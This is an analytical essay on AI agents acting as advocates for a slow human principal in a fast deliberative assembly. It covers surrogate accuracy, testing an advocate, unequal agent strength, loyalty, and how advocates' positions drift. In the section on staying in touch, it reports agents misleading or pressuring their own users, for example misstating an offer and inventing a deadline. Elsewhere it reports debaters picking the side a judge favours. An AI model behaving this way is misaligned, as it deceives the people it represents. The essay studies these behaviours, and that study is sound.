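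These figures aren't directly comparable with the ones for AI agents, because the questions and the number of possible answers differ, but the errors are comparable. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) tested relatives against a crude rule based on what most Americans want. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and relatives were right in 78.4% of the same scenarios.

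A study of stroke treatment with the same main title as the 2006 review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, shows that stand-ins can have high overall accuracy but still miss most refusals. In one scenario, they predicted correctly 96% of the time whether a patient would accept a clot-dissolving drug. But nearly all the patients accepted it, and the stand-ins identified only one of the five patients out of 200 who would have refused.

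In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues against building a model of the patient at all. The paper considers proposals to fine-tune a language model on a patient's digital records and ask it what the patient would want. If the records contain real evidence of the patient's wishes, people can read that evidence directly, in context. Otherwise, the model relies on what similar people want and makes its answer sound personal.

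Marchegiani's dilemma leaves out cases in between. Park and colleagues estimate that their interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Inference is useful in the latter cases, and it is most of what an overnight advocate has to do. But the argument suggests a rule for the remaining half, where the interviews gave no basis for an answer. The advocate should treat a question about Ana's views as open unless it can point to a passage in her record that supports an answer.

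### An acceptance test for Ana's advocate

Ana can test her advocate before the debate starts. She answers several dozen questions about planets, risk, fairness and future people, and holds back a third of her answers. The advocate learns from the rest and then predicts the ones it hasn't seen. She should hold back whole topics, because predicting her view of mining on asteroids proves little if the advocate already knows what she thinks of mining on moons.

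The advocate needs competitors. One is the same model with only Ana's demographic details. Another is the average answer, which requires some other people to answer the same questions. A simple score compares the advocate's errors with those of the average answer:

score = 1 − (sum of the advocate's squared errors) / (sum of the average answer's squared errors)

A perfect advocate scores 1, and one that is no better than the average answer scores 0. In the 20-question example, the average answer's squared errors add up to 18 × 4² + 2 × 50² = 5,288, and the squared errors of the advocate that had learned about Ana add up to 20 × 10² = 2,000. This advocate scores 0.62, although its overall accuracy was lower than the average answer's, because squaring gives large errors more weight and the average answer makes its largest errors where Ana is unusual.

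Ana should then look separately at the questions on which she is, say, more than 20 points from the average. Some of those answers will be flukes that she wouldn't repeat, so she can answer the held-back questions twice, two weeks apart, using her first answers to pick out the unusual questions and her second to score the advocate. How well her first answers predict her second is also a fairer standard for the advocate than perfect accuracy.

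She needs enough unusual questions to tell whether the advocate is doing better than chance. On ten yes-or-no questions, an advocate that guessed at random would get at least seven right about 17% of the time.

Part of the test should resemble the advocate's job. Park's models learned so little from interviews about behaviour in economic games that Ana should include trades, such as choosing between waiting 60 years with two planets opened and waiting 40 years with none. She should also add a few questions she can't answer herself, and check that the advocate asks her about them instead of inventing a view. To apply Jarrett's definition, she and the advocate can vote separately on the same ten draft agreements, then she can check which would pass under majority rule and which would pass if her consent were required.

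If the advocate does no better than the demographic baseline on Ana's unusual views, giving it more general information about her probably won't help. A short interview on the topics it got wrong might, and the advocate can then be tested again on different questions. If it still fails on a topic, Ana can write her position into the mandate word for word and forbid the advocate to concede anything on that topic without asking her.

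## Keeping advocates equal in strength and loyal to their principals

An advocate that passes Ana's test knows what she thinks, but it may still lose to a stronger advocate or serve somebody else's interests. Making it as fast as the other members solves neither problem. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) lists speed as one of five qualities that make some AI agents more useful than others, along with intelligence, reliability, access to tools, and disposition, such as how aggressively an agent negotiates. The number of agents also matters, because someone who can afford a hundred can explore many lines of argument at once, although the gains shrink if the agents are all alike.

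Sharp and colleagues expect people with fewer alternatives to rely more on their agents, which exposes them more to an agent's faults. Ana has almost no alternative to her advocate. Members who think at the assembly's speed can step in when their advocates make mistakes, but she can't until morning.

### A market with stronger and weaker agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports on a small market in which AI agents of unequal strength traded on people's behalf. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the market among its own staff in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell and how their agent should negotiate. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

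Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, and participants didn't learn which market it was or how the four differed until the end. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

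Anthropic compared the prices of items that sold in more than one market. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so Opus's advantage was about 13% when selling and 12% when buying. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 11 ranked Haiku's results above Opus's. These participants could compare four sets of results, which Ana can't do because she will wake up to a single agreement.

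The evidence on prices is stronger than the evidence on what people noticed. Both price differences were statistically significant, although Anthropic warns that the estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities. The 17-to-11 split doesn't differ significantly from an even one, but a significant result would have required at least 20 of the 28 people to prefer Opus's results, so the study could easily have missed a moderate ability to spot the better agent. An average fairness rating of 4 could also come from averaging deals that were unfair in opposite directions.

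*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which had agents bargain over 100 real products, including cars and homes, also found that stronger models can get better deals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) looked at contracts between buyers and suppliers. One side or the other accepted a loss in 22.4% of the deals reached by the weakest group of models, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. A weak advocate can therefore hurt its principal even when the opponent isn't clever.

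### From prices to moral arguments

Project Deal could measure each agent's advantage because every deal had a price, but a moral debate has no equivalent measure. If the assembly moves from waiting a century to waiting 60 years, nobody can calculate how much of the change came from good reasons and how much from a skilful advocate. The market's figures therefore can't show how much a weak advocate would disadvantage Ana in such a debate.

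The market also differed from deliberation in that each extra dollar for a seller came from a buyer. If another member's advocate wins by finding a real flaw in the case for waiting, Ana gains too, assuming she wants to hold the correct view. But a strong advocate might also bury a sound objection under clever replies, and Ana would struggle to tell from a summary which had happened.

The results apply best to the part of the debate that most resembles a market, when advocates trade years of waiting against untouched planets. At k = 1,000, one night gives them 333 days to bargain, and a disadvantage too small to notice in one trade could recur in every trade. Ana also can't walk away from a binding vote the way a buyer can walk away from a bike.

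### How instructions changed an agent's influence

Two advocates running on the same model can still differ in influence because of what their principals told them. Anthis and colleagues tested this in 5,947 discussions among AI agents, separate from their study with human participants. In each discussion, agents for five simulated people argued over the same kind of four-part budget, which the AI Policy Writer again redrafted after each round. The researchers randomly varied the agents' instructions, speaking order and models.

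They measured influence by how close the final budget came to the one a person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets, in percentage points)

Suppose someone wants to split the money 60, 20, 10 and 10, and the group settles on 40, 30, 20 and 10. The differences add up to 40, so the similarity is 80, on a scale where identical budgets score 100.

Agents had more influence when they spoke later in the round, or when their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state the person's preferred numbers. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no significant difference. Among the five models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least, while the other three were about equal.

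Anthis and colleagues then repeated the experiment with five models from Google's Gemini family. The first two rows of this table multiply their estimated effects across the whole range of instructions:

| Comparison | Gain in similarity, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Messages of about 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | 3.1 |
| Stating the person's numbers instead of giving none | 2.5 |
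| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 |

Having an agent at all also brought only a small benefit. In the same experiment, the final budget was 6.2 points closer to a person's wishes when that person had an agent in the group than when they had none. Writing long messages instead of very short ones therefore gave more than half as much benefit as being represented.

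The Policy Writer was itself a language model, instructed to reflect what the agents said. A longer message gave it more to reflect, and the last message may have influenced it more because it was the most recent. Members who vote may be harder to sway through message length or order. They may also punish an advocate for refusing to compromise, which the Policy Writer had no reason to do.

If the same tricks do work in an assembly, everyone has a reason to use them. Once every advocate is long-winded and stubborn, nobody has an advantage and the debate is worse. Principals may encourage this, since human participants with less cooperative agents were keener to be represented. But advocates don't seem to need to lie about their principals' positions. In the main experiment, telling an agent to demand more than the person wanted worked less well than stating the true numbers, and in the repeat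 it worked no better. Ana's advocate can say that she is at 80 without revealing the shortest wait she would accept.

### Why aggressive instructions failed in the market

Some employees in Project Deal told their agents to bargain hard, including one who asked for an agent that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first". These instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, how much they sold for or how much buyers paid. The agents weren't simply ignoring their instructions. When one employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, the agent kept up the act throughout.

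The two studies seem to disagree about whether instructions matter, but they tested them differently. Anthis and colleagues assigned instructions at random to tens of thousands of agents, so they could detect small effects. Anthropic compared employees who chose to ask for aggression with those who didn't, and its sample of 69 people could have been too small to detect a modest effect. Stubborn agents also faced different consequences in the two studies. A buyer in the market could ignore a stubborn seller and deal with someone else, whereas the Policy Writer had to produce a budget and couldn't leave anyone out.

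The studies agree more about the effect of numbers than about the effect of tone. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that gap came from their asking prices, which averaged about $26 higher. This doesn't prove that a high asking price works, because their items may have been worth more, but it fits the finding that agents had more influence when they stated a number.

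The models also differed more in the market. Opus and Haiku were the top and bottom of one company's range, and the gap between them may have mattered more than anything an employee could say in a ten-minute interview. Instructions can matter more when the models are closer in ability, as the Gemini models appeared to be.

*Agentic Interactions* (2026) gives another reason to take instructions seriously. People in an experimental market wrote instructions for agents that bargained for them. Who wrote the instructions affected the results as much as the information or code the agents shared, and often more. Results varied at least as much as when people negotiated in person. The study calls the skill of directing an agent "machine fluency" and suggests it could become a new source of inequality. If so, giving everyone the same model would still favour people who are good at briefing it.

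### Principals who agree with the model

An advocate may also argue better for some positions than for others. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* with four models and 145 questions that had no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They first asked each model for its view several times, in different words, and kept only the questions on which all four gave consistent answers. The models then debated one another, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners.

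All four were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had already favoured. In an assembly, this would help principals whose side their advocate's model already favours. If the model favours settling the planets at once, a member at 10 gets a more persuasive advocate than Ana does, even if both advocates run on the same model and follow their instructions perfectly.

The reason is less clear. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which side each model favoured, it rated the arguments *against* a model's own view as clearer and more relevant, and those arguments also cited more evidence. So the models won more often with the arguments that GPT-5 rated lower. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing for something one doesn't believe may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as lying does in humans, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI.

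The judge's own opinions may explain the puzzle. Across repeated debates on the same question, the judge picked the same side about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. If it shared many of the debaters' views, debaters arguing for what they believed were often telling the judge what it already thought. Ana is at a disadvantage under either explanation, but the remedies differ. If her advocate argues badly for views it doesn't share, she should choose a model that agrees with her. If the judge is biased, changing advocates won't help, and the assembly should not let language models decide who has won.

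These models are old, and the study had no human judges. It also found that models often chose to defend whichever side they expected the judge to like. This is another reason Ana's mandate should fix the position her advocate defends.

### What a principal gains by staying in touch

Members who can follow the debate have another advantage, even if all advocates are identical. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations between AI agents, using eight models and seven games. Some agents worked alone from a full description of what their user wanted. Others could consult a user, played by another AI model, before and during the negotiation, and needed that user's consent to close a deal.

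Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one. The gain fell to 7.0% when the user joined the opening conversation but gave only neutral replies afterwards, and there was no gain when the user gave only neutral replies throughout. Ana can have the opening conversation before she goes to bed, but faster members can keep advising their advocates all night, so they may also get the rest of the gain.

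She might lose less than these figures suggest. The gains were largest in simple contests over a price or a sum of money. Having a user present made no significant difference in two games where players divided several kinds of goods and could both benefit from a trade, and trading years for planets is more like those games.

Agents that stay in touch with their users during a negotiation can still be disloyal. In 14.3% of the games with a user, agents misled or pressured the user they were working for. One reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Another said it would finalise the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. Misleading or pressuring the user was unrelated to how much the agents earned, so a good deal isn't evidence that the agent reported honestly. An agent working alone has no user to mislead during the negotiation,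 so the experiment can't show whether absent users get more loyal agents.

### Agents that answer to their users

The company that runs an advocate may have interests of its own. If it also sells ships to settlers, it would benefit if Ana lost the vote. It could make her advocate slightly quicker to compromise without rewriting her instructions, and she might never notice.

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) raise this concern about shopping, search and social media. They expect that the companies that dominate those markets, or others hoping to replace them, will control most AI agents by default. These "platform agents" could know their users as well as a close friend and use that knowledge to steer them. Switching would also be hard, because a new agent would have to learn everything about the user again.

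Kapoor and colleagues call for "agent advocates", which act only for their users and run on the users' own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. They propose public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, open technical standards, and regulation to stop platforms from shutting out rival agents. Each agent would carry credentials that describe its abilities and identify someone accountable for it. Users could then tell their agents to deal only with equally capable ones, which might discourage an arms race.

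Refusing to deal with stronger advocates could help Ana in a market, where her agent can look for another buyer. In an assembly, it might leave her with nobody to talk to, so the assembly would have to set the capability limit for everyone.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that making an agent loyal is "far from solved", and that a company might build loyal agents at first and later change its mind. A model with open weights, which anyone can download and run, gives some protection because Ana could keep using the version she tested. But she would still have to test whether it takes her side, because she couldn't tell that from the weights.

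A loyal advocate can help only if it is allowed to take part. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) write in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that websites often treat AI agents as malicious bots. They cite a preliminary injunction in a case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, which suggests that an agent may need the platform's permission as well as its user's. They argue for a strong presumption that anyone entitled to use a service may send an authenticated agent instead. A platform could restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and only by the least restrictive means. Under a similar rule, Ana's seat in the assembly would include the right to send an advocate, and the assembly's host couldn't exclude it merely because it was inconvenient.

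### Firms and states would have advocates too

In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues that people could lose power to firms and states even if everyone had a capable and loyal advocate. "Gradual disempowerment" is the idea that humans may slowly lose influence as AI takes over the work that institutions now need them to do. Kulveit had helped write a paper that recommended AI delegates as a partial remedy, and still thinks they would help a little.

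As a rough illustration, suppose people hold 60% of the power to act in the world, and corporations and states hold 20% each. If everyone gets an AI representative, corporations and states will presumably get them too, and can pay for better ones. If representatives make people twice as capable but make corporations and states five times as capable, people's share of power falls from 60% to 37.5%, even though they can do more than before.

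Big companies can already hire better lawyers than most people can. But Kulveit points out that companies currently rely on human brains, so a clever individual can sometimes outsmart one. That limit disappears when a company can buy more machine intelligence than its opponent. AI may also suit companies better than individuals, because a company's thinking is now spread across many employees who misunderstand one another and lose information, and AI could prevent much of that.

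Kulveit thinks that giving people and companies equally capable models wouldn't be enough, because a company's agents can share information and pursue one strategy, while people's agents serve millions of different goals. Kulveit concludes that people need institutions as well as representatives, including something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

Kulveit admits that nobody has a good theory of how differences in intelligence affect bargaining. Project Deal offers modest evidence. Its weaker agents lost some money on each item but still made deals that people considered fair. That market was friendly, though, and a company determined to win might exploit a weak agent much more.

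In the comments on Kulveit's post, one reader proposes that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI, which citizens could customise with their own values. These AIs would debate under fixed rules in a parliament as large as the population. The reader agrees that a free-for-all would be dangerous, because the rich would buy more AIs, and smarter and faster ones, while reckless people would gain an edge by supervising theirs less. The reader therefore thinks the plan works only if the government, or a powerful AI with good values, bans such a free-for-all.

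This proposal deals with much of Kulveit's objection inside the assembly, because companies would have no AIs there. But everyone would depend on the government for their advocate, and it could weaken all of its critics' advocates at once. Another commenter argues that equal AIs would still favour the rich, who could use theirs to carry out plans that need a lot of capital. A third thinks that representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do, so companies wouldn't have all the advantages of coordination.

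For Ana, coordination may be the most useful of these ideas. Slow people disagree about many things, but they share an interest in longer pauses and provisional agreements. Their advocates could form a bloc on those questions and argue separately about the planets.

### Four remedies and their gaps

An assembly could adopt several rules to make its advocates more equal:

| Rule | What it equalises | What it leaves unequal |
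|---|---|---|
| Equal models | Basic ability and speed | Skill in writing instructions, and how closely each principal agrees with the model |
| Equal message budgets | How much each advocate can say | Private preparation, and how many words each view needs |
| Rotated turns | Each advocate's average place in the speaking order | Who speaks last before the final vote |
| Independence from the provider | Exposure to a company's interests | Money, technical skill and faults in the model itself |

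To keep the models equal, the assembly could give everyone the same model or let people choose among models of similar ability. Using a single model is simpler, but it gives an advantage to people whose views match its biases and makes the advocates more likely to make the same mistakes. If people could choose, Ana could pick a model that argues well for waiting. But the assembly would have to decide what counts as similar ability, and models with similar scores on general tests may not be equally persuasive.

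If the assembly limits messages, it also needs to limit computing. Otherwise a rich member can have a hundred copies of an advocate draft each 100-word speech and send only the best. The assembly can enforce a computing limit on its own machines, but it can't easily stop members from preparing speeches on other machines. Equal budgets also favour familiar views, because an advocate can defend a popular position in a sentence, while Ana's advocate may need several paragraphs to explain her position. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a fixed number of turns to use whenever it likes, though they haven't tested this. Ana's advocate could then save its turns for the arguments that matter most to her.

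With five advocates and five rounds, rotation gives each advocate every place in the order once, but one still speaks last in the final round. Carro and colleagues found that when debaters took turns, the second speaker had a strong advantage in all but one of the pairings. They also ran debates in which both sides wrote at the same time, which removes that advantage. The assembly could have advocates write their closing statements at the same time too, although nobody could then answer a misleading one before the vote.

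The assembly could test its rules by copying the design of Project Deal. Before the real debate, it could run rehearsals on an unrelated question, swapping the models behind the advocates while keeping each principal's instructions the same. At k = 1,000, a 30-day rehearsal takes 43 minutes of Ana's time, and AI advocates could run many rehearsals in parallel. If a principal's results improve whenever a particular model represents them, the models aren't equally effective advocates. The members would still have to judge whether that model wins by making better arguments, because they might not want to remove that advantage.

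## How an advocate's positions drift from its principal's

Equal advocates can still stop representing the people who sent them. Suppose Ana's advocate passes every test at bedtime and argues for 80, as she would, but is arguing for 60 by breakfast. This growing gap between an advocate's position and its principal's is called drift. Unlike an initial error, such as placing Ana at 65 after misreading her interview, drift develops during the debate.

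An advocate can also make a concession without drifting. If its mandate allows, it can accept a 60-year wait while still telling everyone that Ana wants 100 years. It has drifted when it argues or votes as if she wanted only 60.

### Four causes of a widening gap

| Cause | Example | Is it a fault in the advocate? |
|---|---|---|
| Pull towards the model prior | The model would answer 40 if it represented nobody, and the advocate slides towards 40 | Yes |
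| Yielding to other agents | Most members are at 50, and the advocate moves towards them without hearing a better argument | Yes |
| Persuasion by a good argument | A member points out a real flaw in the case for waiting | Not in itself, but acting on it without Ana's approval can be |
| Change in the principal | Ana talks to a friend and moves to 70 while her advocate stays at 80 | No, unless she told the advocate and it failed to adjust |

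The size of the gap isn't enough to identify its cause. An advocate that moves from 80 to 60 may have given way to a majority at 50, been persuaded by a good argument, or moved towards its model's prior, which happens to lie nearby. Researchers separate these causes by controlling what an agent hears. They can ask it the same question again with no discussion, show it only the other agents' answers, or show it their reasons as well.

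### The pull of the model's own view

Researchers noticed this pull in models that are now old. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 play Republicans and Democrats debating topics such as climate change. A "default" agent, told only that it was an American, showed the model's own view. The partisan agents moved towards that view, even when the default agent was absent. Pairs of Republican agents also became more moderate, whereas like-minded people often become more extreme after talking to one another. When the researchers further trained another model on Republican answers, the same characters shifted towards the Republican side.

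*The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger experiment with newer models. Groups of agents discussed 1,754 yes-or-no questions about personal conduct and the news. Each agent received some of the relevant facts and a starting position, and the group talked for three rounds. In 59% to 76% of cases, the group's majority matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly. The rate depended on the model, the type of question and who could hear whom.

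Chance alone would match the model's answer half the time, so the pull toward that answer looks moderate. Some of the matches may also have occurred because the evidence led both the group and the model to the same answer. The result suggests that starting positions often change, but it doesn't measure how much of each change came from the model's prior.

The groups also lost facts. With GPT-4.1 on news questions, 68% of the most important facts disappeared after three rounds in which every agent heard every other, compared with 19% when the agents wrote three rounds without hearing one another. Wan and colleagues found that telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but made little difference to how many facts survived.

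An advocate could therefore still be at 80 in the morning but no longer have Ana's reason for that number, and someone who checked only the number would not notice.

A model's position can drift even without discussion. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had ten agents running on the same model discuss subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. After each round, every agent answered the same six questions, and its answers placed it on a scale from −1 to 1. In a control condition, the agents answered the questions repeatedly without discussion.

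When the agents had fairly firm but uncommitted characters, those running on Claude Opus 5 converged even without communicating. The standard deviation of their positions fell from 0.47 to 0.14, almost the same as the 0.16 they reached after a discussion. Someone who compared only their positions before and after the discussion would have wrongly attributed the convergence to the discussion rather than the model. Under the same no-communication condition, the positions of agents running on GPT-4.1 spread out instead, to a standard deviation of 0.60.

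### Yielding to other agents

To measure how much an agent yields to others, researchers have to subtract the changes it would have made anyway. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, using five GPT-4o agents and 1,040 multiple-choice questions on which the agents had disagreed. Each agent reconsidered its answer under three separate conditions: with no information about the others, with their answers only, and with their answers and reasoning.

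Agents changed 37% of their answers when simply asked to reconsider. Of the answers they kept, they switched 29% to another agent's answer after seeing only what the others had chosen. These switches are the clearest cases of yielding, because the agents had no new argument to consider. Agents switched another 487 answers, or 9% of the total, only when they could also read the others' reasoning.

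An argument that changes an advocate's position isn't necessarily a good one. Of those 487 switches, 34% replaced a right answer with a wrong one, 30% did the reverse, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. The switches that followed bare answers were slightly better, with 36% corrections and 31% new errors. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because the 487 had already withstood the bare answers.

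The rates also vary greatly between models. When asked to reconsider alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

An advocate's explanation for changing its position may not show whether it yielded to the other advocates. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) studied three small open-weight models on questions that included moral dilemmas and public policy. They made each agent answer immediately after reading the others' messages, before it could write any reasoning. Between 49% and 65% of the changes that agents made in debate were already present at that point, compared with 13% to 35% when agents reconsidered alone.

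In many cases, then, the agent wrote its reasons after its answer had changed. Arguments still had an effect. On questions about values, the reasoning in another agent's message accounted for about two-thirds of the message's influence. But if Ana's advocate gives her a thoughtful explanation of its move to 60, the explanation may have had no part in the move.

After 12 rounds of debate, 94% to 99% of initially divided groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% when agents reconsidered alone. In shorter debates that began with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement, the original majority won 73% to 83% of the time. Batra and colleagues calculated that three agents were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters after 12 rounds of debate. An assembly whose advocates behaved this way would lose most of the benefit of having many voters, even if the advocates had started with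 independent views.

People sometimes give way to others in discussion, so an advocate that imitates Ana perfectly should sometimes change its position too. The question is whether models do this more than people. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) collected discussions among 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four. Each participant privately rated their opinion on a six-point scale before and after exchanging posts and messages with the other three in turn. The researchers then built a digital twin of each participant, gave it that person's starting opinion and reasons, and ran the discussions again.

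| Group | Change in the spread of public opinions | Change in the spread of private opinions |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Twins on Llama 3.1 8B | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| The same model after fine-tuning on human discussions | −0.11 | −0.06 |

The spread is the standard deviation within a group, so a larger negative number means more convergence. The twins' private opinions converged more than three times as much as people's. Like people, the twins moved towards their partners, but more strongly. Fine-tuning brought the model close to the human figures, with its private opinions converging slightly less than people's. The model is small and old, but the other models Chuang and colleagues tested without fine-tuning also tended to converge too much.

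### Changing the answer but keeping the premise

An agent can also switch its answer while still internally representing the premise behind the old one. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for such cases using questions that need an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is, a model has to identify Spain before it can answer Madrid. After an agent answered correctly by itself, three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. As the agent answered again, Ni and Zou examined its internal activity for signs of the intermediate step, "Spain", which nobody had mentioned.

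In three of the four models, agents that had switched to the wrong answer still carried clear signs of the original step. In the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, the signs were almost absent until Ni and Zou hid the agent's earlier answer from it. They also tried strengthening the original step inside the models, which sometimes brought back the right answer in two Qwen models.

These findings show that an agent can change its stated answer without a change in everything the model has computed. They don't show that the agents secretly believed their first answer, because the models may have worked out the intermediate step again from the question. The questions were also factual, and Ana's 80 doesn't have to be deduced from a fact such as the location of a church. But if Ana's advocate votes for 50 while still representing her reasons for 80, it has yielded without being persuaded, and counting it as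 a convert would overstate how much the assembly agrees.

### Some models drift much more than others

In another part of their experiment, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave the agents strong commitments. Five were firmly for the subsidies, like a climate scientist who thought them a moral necessity, and five were firmly against. This is closer to an advocate's job. The table converts the distances they moved to Ana's scale from 0 to 100:

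| Model | Stayed on their side without discussion | Stayed on their side after discussion | Average movement without discussion | Average movement after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 10 points | 8 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 100% | 6 points | 9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 97% | 4 points | 12 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 90% | 8 points | 17 points |
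| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 60% | 13 points | 26 points |

No agent changed sides when it heard nobody else, so the changes of side arose in discussion. Even without discussion, though, agents on Claude Opus 5 moved 13 points on average. An advocate that moved that far, from 80 to 67, would still count as being on Ana's side.

Only 20% of the Opus agents crossed to the other side, so the other 20% not included in the 60% figure presumably ended exactly in the middle.

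Drift can also make an advocate more extreme. During discussion, GPT-4.1's pro-subsidy agents moved from the equivalent of about 84 to about 96 on Ana's scale. If her advocate did this, it would misrepresent her just as one that conceded too much would, and she might be slower to object because it would still seem to be on her side.

Each group ran on a single model, and the researchers repeated each discussion only three to five times. The ranking of models was similar when less committed agents discussed a four-day working week, but both topics concern economic policy. The results therefore don't show which model would best keep to an assigned view in a debate about planets. Even so, a principal can't assume that two capable models will keep to an assigned view equally well.

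Another experiment found that models rarely changed their positions. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models debate 50 opinion questions, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. The models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies but in only 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Yet a model's final choice was the same as its first in 92% to 97% of comparisons.

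The difference probably comes from whose views the models were defending. Qian's models started from their own answers, so the pull toward their prior views would have kept them there. An advocate defends an assigned view, and the same pull may draw it away from that view. Multiple-choice answers can also hide smaller shifts. When another model pushed back, Qwen3.8-27B usually kept its choice, but in 46 of 55 cases its rating of its own earlier statement fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree".

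Qian's results are still a good reason not to judge drift by tone, because an advocate that repeatedly tells the other members they are right may not have changed its position at all.

### An anchor on the principal's first view

A simple model of opinion change that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen set out in 1990 helps explain why some advocates settle near their principals and others don't. In their model, each person repeatedly averages their current position with other people's but keeps some attachment to their starting view. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey, describes the starting view as a fixed, private opinion and the changing position as the one a person expresses.

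For one advocate facing a group that doesn't move, the rule is:

x(t + 1) = θ × x(0) + (1 − θ) × [w × x(t) + (1 − w) × m]

Here x(0) is the principal's original view, x(t) is the advocate's position after t rounds, and m is the average position of the other members. The weight w is how much the advocate's last position counts relative to m. The anchor, θ, is the share of each new position that comes from the principal's original view. Both w and θ run from 0 to 1.

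*Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives the version for a whole group:

y(t + 1) = (I − Θ)W y(t) + Θ y(0)

In this version, y lists everyone's positions, W contains the weight each participant gives to every other, Θ contains each participant's anchor, and I is the identity matrix.

In Ana's case, x(0) is 80. This example assumes the other voices stay at 50 and the advocate weights its own last position and theirs equally, so w = 0.5. With no anchor, the advocate's position after one round is halfway between 80 and 50, which is 65. With an anchor of 0.5, its position is halfway between Ana's 80 and that 65, which is 72.5.

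| Round | No anchor (θ = 0) | Half the weight on Ana's view (θ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 65 | 72.5 |
| 2 | 57.5 | 70.6 |
| 3 | 53.75 | 70.2 |
| Eventually | 50 | 70 |

The anchored advocate stops at 70 because averaging 70 with the group's 50 gives 60, and moving halfway from 60 to Ana's 80 brings it back to 70. Without an anchor, the advocate keeps moving until it reaches the group's position.

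Ana loses ten points even when half the weight stays permanently on her original view. To keep the loss to five, the anchor has to be at least 0.71. Only an anchor of 1 prevents all movement, and an advocate with that anchor would be a strict delegate.

Without an anchor, giving more weight to the advocate's own last position only slows the drift. If w rises to 0.9, the advocate moves from 80 to 77, then to 74.3, and eventually to 50, because each round starts from a position that has already drifted. A language model that sees only its own recent speeches is in a similar situation, so the software should show it Ana's original instructions and reasons in every round, along with what it said last.

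Some evidence suggests that this kind of reminder matters. When Ni and Zou hid an agent's earlier answer, the share of Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in to the others rose from 8% to 89%. The earlier answer was also the original one, so the experiment can't show whether being reminded of the earlier answer or of the original one made the difference. Hiding the answer had the opposite effect on Llama, which gave in 71% of the time instead of 90%. Ana would have to test reminders on the model she plans to use.

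The averaging rule is only an approximation. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues fitted several classical models to their less committed agents' discussions, and the averaging rule fitted best for three of the six language models. A model with a pull towards a common point fitted better for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and one with a pull towards the extremes fitted better for Claude Sonnet 5. Other members won't stay fixed at 50 either. If they listen to Ana's advocate, some will move towards her, and if they have anchors of their own, the assembly may never fully agree.

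### What speed adds

Under the averaging rule, the advocate's position moves once per round, however long the round takes, so a faster assembly fits more rounds into one of Ana's nights. If an assembly at k = 1,000 holds one round a day in its own time, the 20 rounds in the electric-car experiment would take 29 minutes of Ana's time. The three rounds in which Wan's groups lost most of their important facts would take just over four minutes.

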